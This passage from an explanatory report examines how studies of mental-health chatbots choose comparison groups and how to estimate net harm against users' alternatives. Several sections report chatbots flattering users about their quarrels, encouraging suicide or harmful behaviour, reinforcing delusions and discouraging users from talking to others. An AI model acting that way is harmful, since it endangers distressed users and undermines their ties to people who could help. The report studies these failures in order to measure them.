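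| Therapy for young people with depression | Deterioration | 6%, against 13% of controls | Mixed control groups | Result depends on the threshold | Yes, with the same threshold and period |
| Therapy in England and Wales | Lasting bad effects | About 5% of patients | None | Patients judge the cause themselves | Only with chatbot users who answer the same question |

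## Reading chatbot studies by what they compare against

Before using a result from a chatbot study, an assessor should find out what the comparison group received. Researchers have compared chatbots with a waiting list, YouTube, word games, a fellow student and other chatbots. Some widely reported studies have no comparison group because no users took part.

### Waiting lists

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through Meta advertisements. The team randomly assigned them to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait for access. Symptoms of all three conditions improved significantly more in the Therabot group.

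Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* lists the most widely repeated figure, a fall of up to 51% in depression symptoms, among its key takeaways. That figure compares Therabot's users with their own earlier scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. If the average score fell from 16 to 8 with a chatbot and from 16 to 13 on a waiting list, the chatbot's advantage over the waiting list would be 5 points, not 8. Research on waiting lists suggests that people might improve more without the promise of treatment. If the people waiting would have reached 11 without that promise, the chatbot's advantage over no support would be only 3 points.

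The Therabot group got more than conversation. Heinz and colleagues also prompted them daily, and a daily reminder to attend to one's mood might help by itself. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the researchers suggest that Therabot worked because it drew on proven therapies, was available at any hour and could hold a natural conversation. People on the waiting list had none of these, so the trial can't show which mattered.

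Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced that participants could trust Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a mental health professional. But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list and did not assign anyone to a professional. Tappin criticises the university and the press for suggesting that Therabot rivals human therapy, which this comparison cannot establish.

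The trial is more useful to a clinic that has nothing else to offer for a month. Nearly 75% of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side of News' *World's first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide 'gold-standard' care*. For them, going without professional help was a realistic alternative, though some might have looked harder for it if they hadn't joined the trial.

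Most chatbots built on language models have not been given even this test. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of studies of such chatbots tested whether they improved patients' health, compared with 50% for older, rule-based chatbots. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. The benefits were largest at about eight weeks, but there was no substantial effect at three months. An assessor who sees a benefit after four weeks should therefore not assume that it lasts for the six or twelve months that a policy might cover.

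### Videos, word games and other people

People who open a chatbot late at night might otherwise watch a video or lie awake. Few are on a trial's waiting list for one. Tappin describes experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that tested some of these alternatives. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, but did not fall in the other two.

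In another experiment, researchers asked some people to talk to GPT-4 every day for a week and gave others no such instruction. Those who talked to GPT-4 were less lonely on most days. This comparison is closer to the one needed to study chatbots' effect on society, because the control group presumably spent the time as they normally would. However, people who use a chatbot because researchers asked them to may differ from people who seek one out. Tappin also criticizes some of the design and analysis, and points out that none of the experiments compared using a chatbot with spending time with friends or family.

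Another worry is that months of talking to a companion chatbot will gradually change how people get on with each other. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, paid 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

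This result does not rule out a modest effect. If the two groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of their final scores would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but the scale counted both helpful and harmful changes, so the impact was not necessarily harmful. Word games are also a more realistic baseline for someone who uses Replika to pass the time than for someone who turns to it after a divorce.

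Chatbots have done worse in comparisons with human company. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, others talked to Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to Thomas, in *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot*.

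The difference in timing may explain why this result differs from that of the experiment in which GPT-3 did as well as a stranger. In the earlier experiment, people reported a change after a single 15-minute conversation, whereas Li and colleagues measured loneliness at the start and again on day 15. A pleasant conversation can make someone less lonely for an evening without giving them a lasting friendship. Li's data fit this explanation. The University of British Columbia's press release, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journalling, but this relief did not lead to less loneliness.

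The human partners also differed, since an anonymous stranger is gone after 15 minutes, while two first-year students who text every day for two weeks may become acquaintances. Participants with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Lobban's forum users said something similar about helping others. Li's explanation remains a guess, because the researchers did not vary how much support students could give.

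So a chatbot can ease loneliness on a given night about as well as a stranger would, even if a person is the better choice over two weeks. Li's trial suggests that a university with money for student welfare would reduce loneliness more by pairing up its first-years than by buying them a chatbot. But a student alone at midnight has no assigned partner to text, and the realistic alternative may be YouTube. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, also points out that students have many chances to meet people, so the result may not hold for isolated older adults.

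### Other chatbots

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample and had each of them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied how the chatbot gave advice. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no better than that of the hobby group.

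Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many people got worse on two-question screening scales for depression and anxiety, either by crossing the clinical threshold or by scoring at least two points higher. In every group, around 6 to 8% did. Across the whole sample, that is roughly 130 to 180 people who got worse on a given measure within three weeks of talking to a chatbot. Without the hobby group for comparison, a newspaper could have reported that AI advice had harmed these people.

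The hobby group shows that discussing personal problems was probably not what made most of the people who deteriorated worse. It can't show that chatbots are harmless, because everyone in the trial talked to one. If 7% of people would have deteriorated over those weeks anyway, GPT-4o had no effect. If only 5% would have, both kinds of conversation did harm. The trial's results would be the same in either case. A group that spent the 20 minutes reading a magazine would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

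Even the comparison between advice and hobbies is imprecise. If the nine groups were of equal size, about 256 people talked about hobbies, and the margin of error on the difference in deterioration would be about plus or minus 3 percentage points. That is as large as the whole difference between a chatbot and therapy in the invented example of 100 people with low mood.

The paper also shows how easily writers can omit a comparison. Its abstract says that receiving advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, while its discussion says that the conversations temporarily boosted it. Both can be true if wellbeing rose in both groups but rose less among people who had been talking about their problems. In that case, "reduced" means only that these people felt worse than the hobby group.

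The trial also doesn't show what happens to people who use chatbots heavily or in a crisis. Each person had one conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one.

The 2026 study of sycophancy in *Science*, which Tappin uses to introduce his argument, contains two comparisons. In its experiments, people discussed a real quarrel with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. This is good evidence for a company deciding how its chatbot should behave, although in one experiment the less flattering chatbot was instructed to condemn its users, and few companies would sell a chatbot like that.

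The study also compared chatbots with people and found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often. But those people were mostly strangers on Reddit or advice columnists. If strangers take the user's side in 40 of 100 quarrels, chatbots would do so in about 60. If the user's sister would do so in 75, the user would get less agreement from the chatbot than from her. Nobody has measured how often people close to the user take their side, so the 49% doesn't show whether people hear more flattery now than they did before chatbots.

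Other studies compare new models with old ones to measure how chatbots have changed. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a test by the non-profit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes when a user's distress should have been apparent. The test shows that chatbots have improved on some of the behaviour behind the lawsuits, so a harm estimate for a 2025 model may not apply to its successors.

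### Scoring replies against an ideal

Transluce's conversations involved no real users. Most safety tests, in which researchers score a chatbot's replies against clinical standards, don't involve real users either. These tests are fast and put nobody in danger, but readers can mistake the alarming percentages they produce for rates of harm.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in October 2026, reported on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, gives the details. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and, for each, a weighted list of what a good reply should do. The best of 25 models satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria,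 and the median model satisfied 71.4%.

The most quoted finding is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action that clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) misreports this as models not directing suicidal users to a hotline in about 35% of test conversations. Rein and colleagues read 200 of the conversations with a missing action and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service and 94.5% offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none. Since 5.5% of 35.3% is about 2%, models left users with no route to human help in roughly 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis.

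Two per cent is still a lot if hundreds of thousands of people raise suicidal thoughts each week, but it calls for a different response than 35% would. Neither figure measures how often a person would have done better than the chatbot.

Clinicians' own reference answers satisfied 98.7% of the criteria, but Rein and colleagues warn against treating that score as a human baseline. The clinicians had the criteria in front of them, and a language model wrote the first draft of most answers. A crisis counsellor on a night shift would score lower, partly because the test favours long replies. The leading model's typical reply ran to 747 words, and a counsellor who texted "Are you safe right now?" and waited for an answer would miss most of the criteria.

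*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test of chatbot safety for teenagers. A language model played teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, following scenarios by clinicians, and another model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers told the chatbots that the user was aged 13 to 17 and how to keep them safe.

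Mock and colleagues ran each scenario in several versions and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them. This is a sensible way to search for weaknesses, but the resulting 43.3% overstates how often a typical conversation fails. In individual conversations without the instruction, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

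The comparison between chatbots with and without the instruction is much more informative, because everything else stayed the same. With the instruction, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A regulator could reasonably conclude that companies should tell their models when a user is a teenager, but that this alone won't be enough.

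Counsellors on American crisis lines also fell short of their standards when researchers listened in. To judge whether those teenagers would be safer elsewhere, an assessor therefore needs to know how the alternative would score on the same test.

The ideals that studies compare chatbots against can also conflict. Suhas BN and colleagues tested four models on exercises from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory. They counted it as a failure if a model calmed the patient or interrupted the exercise with crisis resources. DistressBench marks models down for leaving such resources out. Each standard makes sense in its own setting, but a chatbot that cannot distinguish the two settings will fail one of them.

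In some tests, a language model plays the patient and also fills in the symptom questionnaires. Suhas BN and colleagues cite one in which 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots led to deterioration. Because the patients were simulated, this figure is not comparable to the 9.1% of people who got worse in the control groups of online therapy trials. Until researchers show that simulated patients deteriorate when real ones do, the 34.4% is a reason to investigate these chatbots but should not go into the formula for net harm.

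### Giving people the same prompts

A fairer test gives people and chatbots the same messages to answer. The newest comparison with a therapist appears in *Mind Companion* (2026), published in June. Ten therapists or psychiatrists and one psychology graduate student read ten pairs of replies, each with one by a human therapist and one by GPT-5.2, without knowing which was which. They rated the chatbot's replies 5.30 on average for overall therapeutic quality and the therapist's 3.52. The gap is large, but ten pairs are a small sample of what therapists do.

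A larger comparison had a similar result. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared therapists' answers to 90 questions from a public website with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 therapists, and both groups found the chatbots' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive than the therapists'. Yet 74% of participants said they would rather get support from a human therapist if they needed it.

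Scholich, Barr and colleagues reached a much less flattering conclusion about chatbots in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*. They asked 17 therapists to type replies to two scripted scenarios, and gave the same scripts to chatbots available in May 2024. On average, therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while chatbots asked 3.4 times, made 7.4 suggestions and wrote more than three times as many words. The researchers judged general-purpose chatbots unsuitable for these conversations, particularly in a crisis.

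The method may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who rates a finished answer sees whether it is warm and complete, which favors a chatbot that says everything at once. A therapist often uses a reply to find out more about the client, and the benefit comes later. Even Scholich's scripts could not show that benefit, because the client's next message was the same whatever the therapist had asked. Chatbots have also changed a lot since May 2024, so the counts may no longer describe current models.

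These studies often compare chatbots with something less than ordinary therapy. A therapist who answers a stranger's question on a website has no history with that person and no chance to follow up. That answer is a reasonable benchmark for someone who would otherwise post on the website, but a poor one for someone who would otherwise see the same therapist every week. The setting matters in general medicine too. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of empathy ratings, found that chatbots often scored higher than clinicians, but human replies scored higher on dermatology questions.

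For forums, *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) examines how closely a chatbot's replies match those of Reddit users. This can show whether a chatbot doesn't sound like someone who has had the same problem. It is less suited to showing which reply helps more, because a chatbot reply that improved on a poor Reddit reply would match it less closely.

Comparing a chatbot with forum replies also leaves out the posts that nobody answers. A realistic forum benchmark would include those posts and the hours people wait for a reply, and a fair crisis-line benchmark would count unanswered calls. None of these studies tested crisis counsellors on the same prompts during an ordinary shift, the comparison that critics of chatbots' crisis replies most need.

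Even a perfect benchmark would measure only replies, and people can receive an excellent reply and be no better off. In Li's trial, Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, so it would probably have won a blind comparison of messages, but only the students' messages were followed by a fall in loneliness. In the AI Security Institute's trial, the advice was almost always safe and most people said they had followed it, but the group that received advice ended up no better off than people who had talked about their hobbies.

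Response tests are still useful for finding faults that a company should fix before release. If a chatbot encourages a simulated teenager to hide self-harm, nobody needs a trial to know that this is dangerous. But assessors need studies of people to estimate the risk of deterioration among those who use a chatbot.

### The missing trial

No study described here randomly assigned people who wanted emotional support to a chatbot or to whatever they would otherwise have used, and then followed them long enough to see who deteriorated. The experiment in which people gave up AI assistants came closest, but it covered every use of AI and lasted two weeks. Li's trial had a realistic human alternative, but its participants were students and its main outcome was loneliness.

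Researchers could run the missing trial without taking help away from anyone. They could recruit adults with low mood who are looking for support but have not yet used a chatbot for it, and randomly vary what they offer each person in addition to their ordinary options.

| Group | What researchers offer | What a comparison with the first group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary options | A list of local services, forums and crisis lines | |
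| Chatbot | The same list and free access to one named chatbot | Whether offering a chatbot does net harm or good |
| Peer | The same list and a partner to text every day | Whether human contact would do more |

Everyone could still see a therapist, call a friend or do nothing. Researchers should not promise the first group a chatbot later, because that would make it a waiting-list group. Every few weeks, they should ask all three groups where they turned when they felt bad. The first group's answers would show the mix of alternatives people use without a chatbot, and no existing study offers this for the same people whose outcomes it measures.

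Some people in the first group will use ChatGPT anyway, and some in the second will ignore the chatbot. Researchers should still compare everyone as assigned, since dropping those people would make the groups unlike each other. They can then estimate the effect of use itself:

**effect on people who use the chatbot because of the offer = difference in outcomes between groups ÷ difference in chatbot use between groups**

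Suppose that in the group offered a chatbot, 60% use one and 9.2% deteriorate, while in the other group 20% use one and 10% deteriorate. The offer raises use by 40 percentage points and lowers deterioration by 0.8 points, so the chatbot prevents 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 cases of deterioration for every 100 people who use it because of the offer. This assumes that the offer affects people only by getting them to use the chatbot, and that it doesn't put anyone off using it.

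The trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deterioration from 10% to 9.2%. If using the chatbot improved average symptom scores by 0.2 standard deviations, about 2,500 people per group would be enough to detect that, given the same difference in chatbot use between groups. The AI Security Institute recruited almost 2,500 people in total for its trial, so this is ambitious but possible. Symptom scores could be the main outcome, with deterioration as a safety measure that later trials can add data to.

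Six months would be a sensible minimum for the trial, because the benefits in earlier trials had faded by three months. The researchers should be independent of the company that makes the chatbot. They should also record every change to the model, because if the company replaces it halfway through, the results will cover two different products.

Current users need a separate trial, because stopping differs from never starting. Researchers could pay some of them to pause and let them resume whenever they want. People who resume after two bad nights would still count in the group asked to stop. A parliament considering a ban could use data on how many people resume and why.

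People in crisis are the most important group to study and the hardest. Luettgau and colleagues understandably avoided crisis use, partly for ethical reasons, but if every trial does the same, the most serious allegations will never be tested. Many researchers are also unprepared for a crisis that arises during a study. According to a review that Suhas BN and colleagues cite, only 18% of studies in which clients used these systems had a procedure for detecting acute risk, and 16% screened for harmful replies.

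Anyone in immediate danger when they apply should speak to a clinician that day instead of entering the trial. People with suicidal thoughts who are not in immediate danger could take part if every group gets a safety plan, regular calls from a clinician and a number to ring at any hour. The chatbot or the peer would be added to that care. An independent committee should see the results as they arrive and be able to stop the trial. Researchers should filter dangerous replies and publish how many they blocked, as Luettgau and colleagues did, so readers can judge what users might have seen without the filter.

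If someone's risk rises during the trial, staff should step in and, if necessary, end that person's use of the chatbot. They should keep tracking the person's outcomes and count them in the original group. Otherwise, the chatbot's results could leave out the people it harmed most.

These protections make the trial less realistic. Someone who hears from a clinician every week is safer than someone alone, with or without a chatbot. The result would therefore apply to chatbots with human backup, and an assessor could not assume that an unsupervised product does as well.

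A company that tests different ways of showing a crisis line's number during crisis conversations on an ordinary chatbot could also randomly offer some users a counsellor who joins the chat, provided that nobody gets less than the company offers now. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, an American text service, is unsure who follows through on referrals and whether the handover works. Following up with users in each group would help answer both questions.

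None of these trials could compare suicide rates. At the global average rate, about 0.3 suicides would be expected among 7,500 people followed for six months, and even a group at much higher risk would have too few to compare. Researchers will still need death registers to study deaths.

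## Calculating net harm from a mix of alternatives

To find the baseline risk, an assessor multiplies the share of users who would take each alternative by their risk of getting worse under it, and adds up the results:

**baseline risk = (share₁ × risk₁) + (share₂ × risk₂) + … + (shareₙ × riskₙ)**

Net harm is the risk with the chatbot minus this baseline. Every risk must use the same definition of deterioration and the same period.

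Take 1,000 distressed people who use a chatbot for three months. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| What they would otherwise do | Share | Risk of deterioration | People who get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Confide in someone they know | 20% | 8% | 16 |
| Use a forum | 15% | 8% | 12 |
| Call a crisis line | 5% | 7% | 3.5 |
| See a therapist | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| **Baseline** | **100%** | **8.65%** | **86.5** |

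If 8% get worse with the chatbot, that is 80 people, or 6.5 fewer than under the baseline. If therapy were easier to get, so that 30% would see a therapist and only 30% would do nothing, the baseline would fall to 7.65%, or 76.5 people, and the same chatbot would add 3.5 cases.

### The break-even point

Somewhere between those two mixes, the chatbot makes no net difference. Each percentage point of users who would see a therapist instead of doing nothing lowers the baseline by 0.05 points, because their risk falls from 10% to 5%. The original baseline is 0.65 points above the chatbot's risk, so it takes 13 such steps to close the gap:

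**break-even therapy share = 10% + (8.65% − 8%) ÷ (10% − 5%) = 23%**

An assessor who can't estimate the therapy share exactly may still be able to tell whether it is above or below 23%. That threshold falls to 19% if 4% of therapy patients deteriorate and rises to 29% if 6% do. These figures apply only if the extra therapy patients would otherwise have done nothing. If they would have confided in a friend, there is no break-even point, because the baseline would still be 8.05% even if all 20% in that group saw a therapist instead.

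The two surveys of what users would do without a chatbot lead to opposite conclusions about whether it causes net harm. With the risks in the table, the answers of former Ash users imply a baseline of about 8.2%, so the chatbot prevents about 2 cases per 1,000 people. This estimate redistributes those who moved to other AI across the remaining answers and assigns the less common answers a risk of 8%. Verasight's answers imply a baseline of 7.65%, so the chatbot adds 3.5 cases per 1,000. Both surveys have weaknesses, and neither can settle whether the chatbot increases or reduces harm.

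### Varying the inputs

The next table changes one risk at a time and leaves everything else as in the first example.

| Risk varied | Range | Effect of the chatbot per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 6% to 10% | 26.5 fewer to 13.5 more get worse |
| With no support | 9% to 13% | 1.5 to 21.5 fewer |
| Confiding in someone | 6% to 10% | 2.5 to 10.5 fewer |
| Forum | 7% to 10% | 5 to 9.5 fewer |
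| Crisis line | 5% to 10% | 5.5 to 8 fewer |
| Therapy | 4% to 6% | 5.5 to 7.5 fewer |

The ranges for confiding and crisis lines are guesses, since no trial provides a usable figure. The guess about crisis lines hardly matters, because only 5% of users would call one. The chatbot's own risk matters most because it applies to all 1,000 people, and it is the only input that can reverse the result on its own. Several small changes together can also reverse it. If every alternative is at the low end of its range, the chatbot adds 6 cases.

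With no support, the share of people who deteriorate ranges roughly from the 9.1% of controls in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* to the 13% in *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*. Some figures are higher. In *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program*, 22% of the 98 people on the waiting list reliably deteriorated on a depression scale. Using 22% in the example would make the chatbot look very good, with 66.5 fewer people getting worse. But 13% of those who received the gratitude programme also deteriorated, so something about the participants or the scale probably raised both rates. An assessor who uses 22% should therefore expect a higher rate for the chatbot too. If all the risks, including the chatbot's, rise by the same proportion, the net figure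 grows but its sign stays the same.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If researchers followed 1,000 chatbot users and 80 got worse, the margin of error on that count would be about 17 people either way, much more than the net difference of 6.5. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a risk of 8% from one of 8.65%, a trial would need about 28,000 people in each group. With inputs this uncertain, an assessor should report that the chatbot could be slightly better or slightly worse than the alternatives.

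### The precedent of Head Start

Economists faced the same problem when they evaluated Head Start, the publicly funded American preschool programme for disadvantaged children. In 2002 researchers began a trial that assigned places to applicants by lottery. The gains in test scores were modest and seemed to fade quickly, and many commentators concluded that the programme did not work.

Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, showed that this result depended heavily on what the other children did. Of the children who attended Head Start because they won a place, 34% would otherwise have gone to another preschool. The measured effect is therefore a weighted average:

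**overall effect = share from other preschools × effect compared with those preschools + share from home × effect compared with home care**

Kline and Walters estimated that Head Start raised first-year scores by 0.370 standard deviations compared with home care and lowered them by 0.093 compared with other preschools. Without Head Start, 34% of the children would have attended other preschools and 66% would have been cared for at home, so the average effect is 0.34 × (−0.093) + 0.66 × 0.370, or about 0.21. If the two effects stayed the same but 80% would have attended other preschools, the average would have been about zero, and a reader might have concluded that preschool achieves nothing.

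The lottery alone could not separate the two effects, so Kline and Walters also needed a statistical model of how families choose. Their estimate of −0.093 is so imprecise that Head Start could easily be somewhat better than competing preschools. But measured effects were smaller in locations where more children came from other preschools, which supports their analysis.

Kline and Walters don't regard such substitution as a flaw in the trial. A government deciding whether to offer more places needs to know the effect compared with whatever the extra children would otherwise do, and the trial's average effect provides that if those children resemble the ones in the trial. A government that wants to attract different families needs to know the effect compared with each alternative separately, because the mix of alternatives will change. Similarly, a chatbot trial in a city with plenty of therapists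 can't show what effect the chatbot would have in a county with none.

Substitution also affects costs. Kline and Walters' preferred estimate is that each extra dollar of public money spent on Head Start raises children's later after-tax earnings by $1.84. The estimate falls to $1.10 if they ignore the money saved at other subsidised preschools.

These savings disappear if the other preschools are full, because another child takes each vacated place, but that child may benefit. The same applies to therapy with a waiting list. In the first chatbot example, 100 users give up therapy. If 100 people who would have had no support take their places, about 5 fewer of them get worse, and the chatbot's total benefit rises from 6.5 cases prevented to 11.5. In the second example, 300 places open up and 15 fewer people on the waiting list get worse, which turns 3.5 extra cases into 11.5 fewer. The totals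 match because therapists treat the same number of people with or without the chatbot. A health ministry should count the people on the waiting list, provided clinics don't respond to lower demand by cutting staff, but a patient deciding whether to give up a therapist doesn't have the same reason to count them.

### People who choose therapy differ from those who do nothing

The risk for each alternative should be the risk for the users who would take it. People who would see a therapist may be sicker than those who would do nothing, or they may be richer and have more supportive families.

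Before Head Start began, the children who later went to other preschools already scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the rest. *Treatment Effects with Targeting Instruments* (2020) estimated how the children who attended Head Start because of the lottery would have scored without it. Those who would have stayed at home would have scored below average, and those who would have gone to another preschool would have scored more than 0.1 standard deviations above average. The other preschools may account for some of that gap, but some of it existed before the programme.

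Suppose the 100 chatbot users who would otherwise see a therapist are unusually ill, so that 8% of them would get worse in therapy and 12% get worse with the chatbot. The baseline for all 1,000 users rises from 86.5 people getting worse to 89.5. If 80 people still get worse with the chatbot, the chatbot appears to spare 9.5 people instead of 6.5. That total combines 4 extra cases among the would-be therapy patients with 13.5 fewer cases among everyone else. A doctor could use that split to advise the would-be therapy patients to see a therapist, even though the overall figure favours the chatbot.

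To correct for selection, researchers need to know how ill people were before they started using the chatbot, along with their income, previous treatment and support at home. They can then compare users with similar people who took each alternative. Adjustment can't remove unmeasured differences. If people choose their own treatment and researchers assume nothing about those differences, the range of average effects consistent with the data always includes zero, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) shows for outcomes that either happen or don't. For example, if 80 of 1,000 users got worse, anywhere from none to all 1,000 might have got worse without the chatbot.

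### Using a chatbot alongside other support

The formula assumes that each user gives up an alternative, but many give up nothing. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 49% of participants were in therapy, and only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year. The survey recruited people with recent mental health concerns, so these figures won't apply to all users.

For someone who keeps seeing a therapist, the assessor should compare therapy plus the chatbot with therapy alone. Suppose the 8% risk in the example comes from people who had no therapist, and that 70 of the 100 users counted under therapy actually keep their appointments. If the chatbot makes no difference to those 70, their risk stays at 5%. Applying the 8% to them would wrongly add 2.1 cases. Correcting this raises the chatbot's benefit from 6.5 people to 8.6.

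The combination could also be worse than therapy alone, for instance if patients tell the chatbot things they would otherwise have told the therapist, or better, if the chatbot encourages them to seek more help. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbot suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional. The survey can't show that the chatbot caused people to contact someone they trusted, because people with close friends may be more likely to receive and follow a suggestion to talk to one.

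### Harm behind a small net figure

As in the earlier example of 100 people, the net figure doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed. With a net benefit of 6.5 people in 1,000, the chatbot could have harmed anywhere from none to all of the 80 people who got worse. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows how to calculate the narrowest range for this number that the data allow.

Information about users can narrow those limits. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 have previously had psychosis or mania, and 40 of them get worse with the chatbot when only 20 would have without it. Among the other 800, 40 get worse with the chatbot when 66.5 would have without it. The totals are still 80 and 86.5, so an assessor who looked only at them could not rule out that the chatbot harmed no one. But the chatbot must have harmed at least 20 people in the first group.

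In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more reliance on the chatbot and more harmful or destabilising experiences. Overall, 54% had experienced a chatbot encouraging harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking to others or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, the figure was 90.5%. There is no baseline to compare these reports with, and people who are more ill may also get more harmful responses from friends and strangers. But the reports are a good reason to calculate net harm separately for people at higher risk.

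### Keeping suicide separate

Deaths are so rare that combining them with changes in symptoms can hide an increase in deaths. At the global average suicide rate, about 0.02 deaths would occur among 1,000 people in three months. Suppose a million people use the chatbot, and their suicide rate is ten times the global average because they are distressed. About 220 would die in three months under the baseline. If the chatbot raised that risk by 10%, 22 more people would die. The first example implies that 6,500 fewer would deteriorate. Adding the two together gives about 6,480 fewer bad outcomes, a total that doesn't show the extra deaths.

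The assessor should calculate suicide deaths separately, using the share of suicidal users who would turn to each alternative and their risk of death under it. Suicidal users may choose different alternatives from people with low mood, and some may reach a forum that promotes suicide. Since nobody has measured the risk of death under each alternative, the assessor can only calculate how many deaths would result from an assumed change in risk. The formula can't be used to decide whether sparing thousands of people from worse symptoms could justify any extra deaths, because that is a question of values.

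In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reasoned that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week, so if 10% of them use ChatGPT, perhaps 1,500 talked to it and died anyway. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. His rough figure is close to the roughly 1,400 deaths expected among ChatGPT's users if it had no effect, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused deaths or prevented them.

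### An exposure formula for adolescents

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, estimate how many American teenagers encounter poor replies about mental health. They start with the number of conversations each month about a given problem:

**monthly conversations = teenagers who ask AI about mental health × conversations per teenager per month × the chatbot's share of users × how common the problem is**

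They use an estimate of 5.4 million teenagers for the first term, and the second is an assumption. They then weight the conversations by the seriousness of the problem and by how far the chatbot's replies to test scenarios fall short of good practice:

**potential-harm burden = monthly conversations × average of (severity × shortfall in the reply)**

By this method, about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month about self-injury without suicidal intent receive replies with too little empathy or understanding. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, ChatGPT's burden was about 14 times Claude's. But in the formula, ChatGPT's share of users is roughly 20 times Claude's, so its larger burden reflects its popularity, not worse replies.

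Such estimates can help a company or regulator decide which problems to fix first. Yu and colleagues state that the burden does not estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed. It also has no baseline term. If a million teenagers switched to ChatGPT from a forum that gave worse advice, ChatGPT's burden would rise even though the teenagers were getting better replies. A comparison would need to subtract what they would otherwise encounter:

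**net burden = monthly conversations × (average weighted shortfall with the chatbot − average weighted shortfall under the alternatives)**

The second average would use the counterfactual mix, as the baseline risk does. An assessor would have to decide how to score having nobody to talk to, since no reply can be worse than a mediocre one but better than a dangerous one. The result would describe the quality of replies, so researchers would still need evidence of how replies affect teenagers.

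### Common errors

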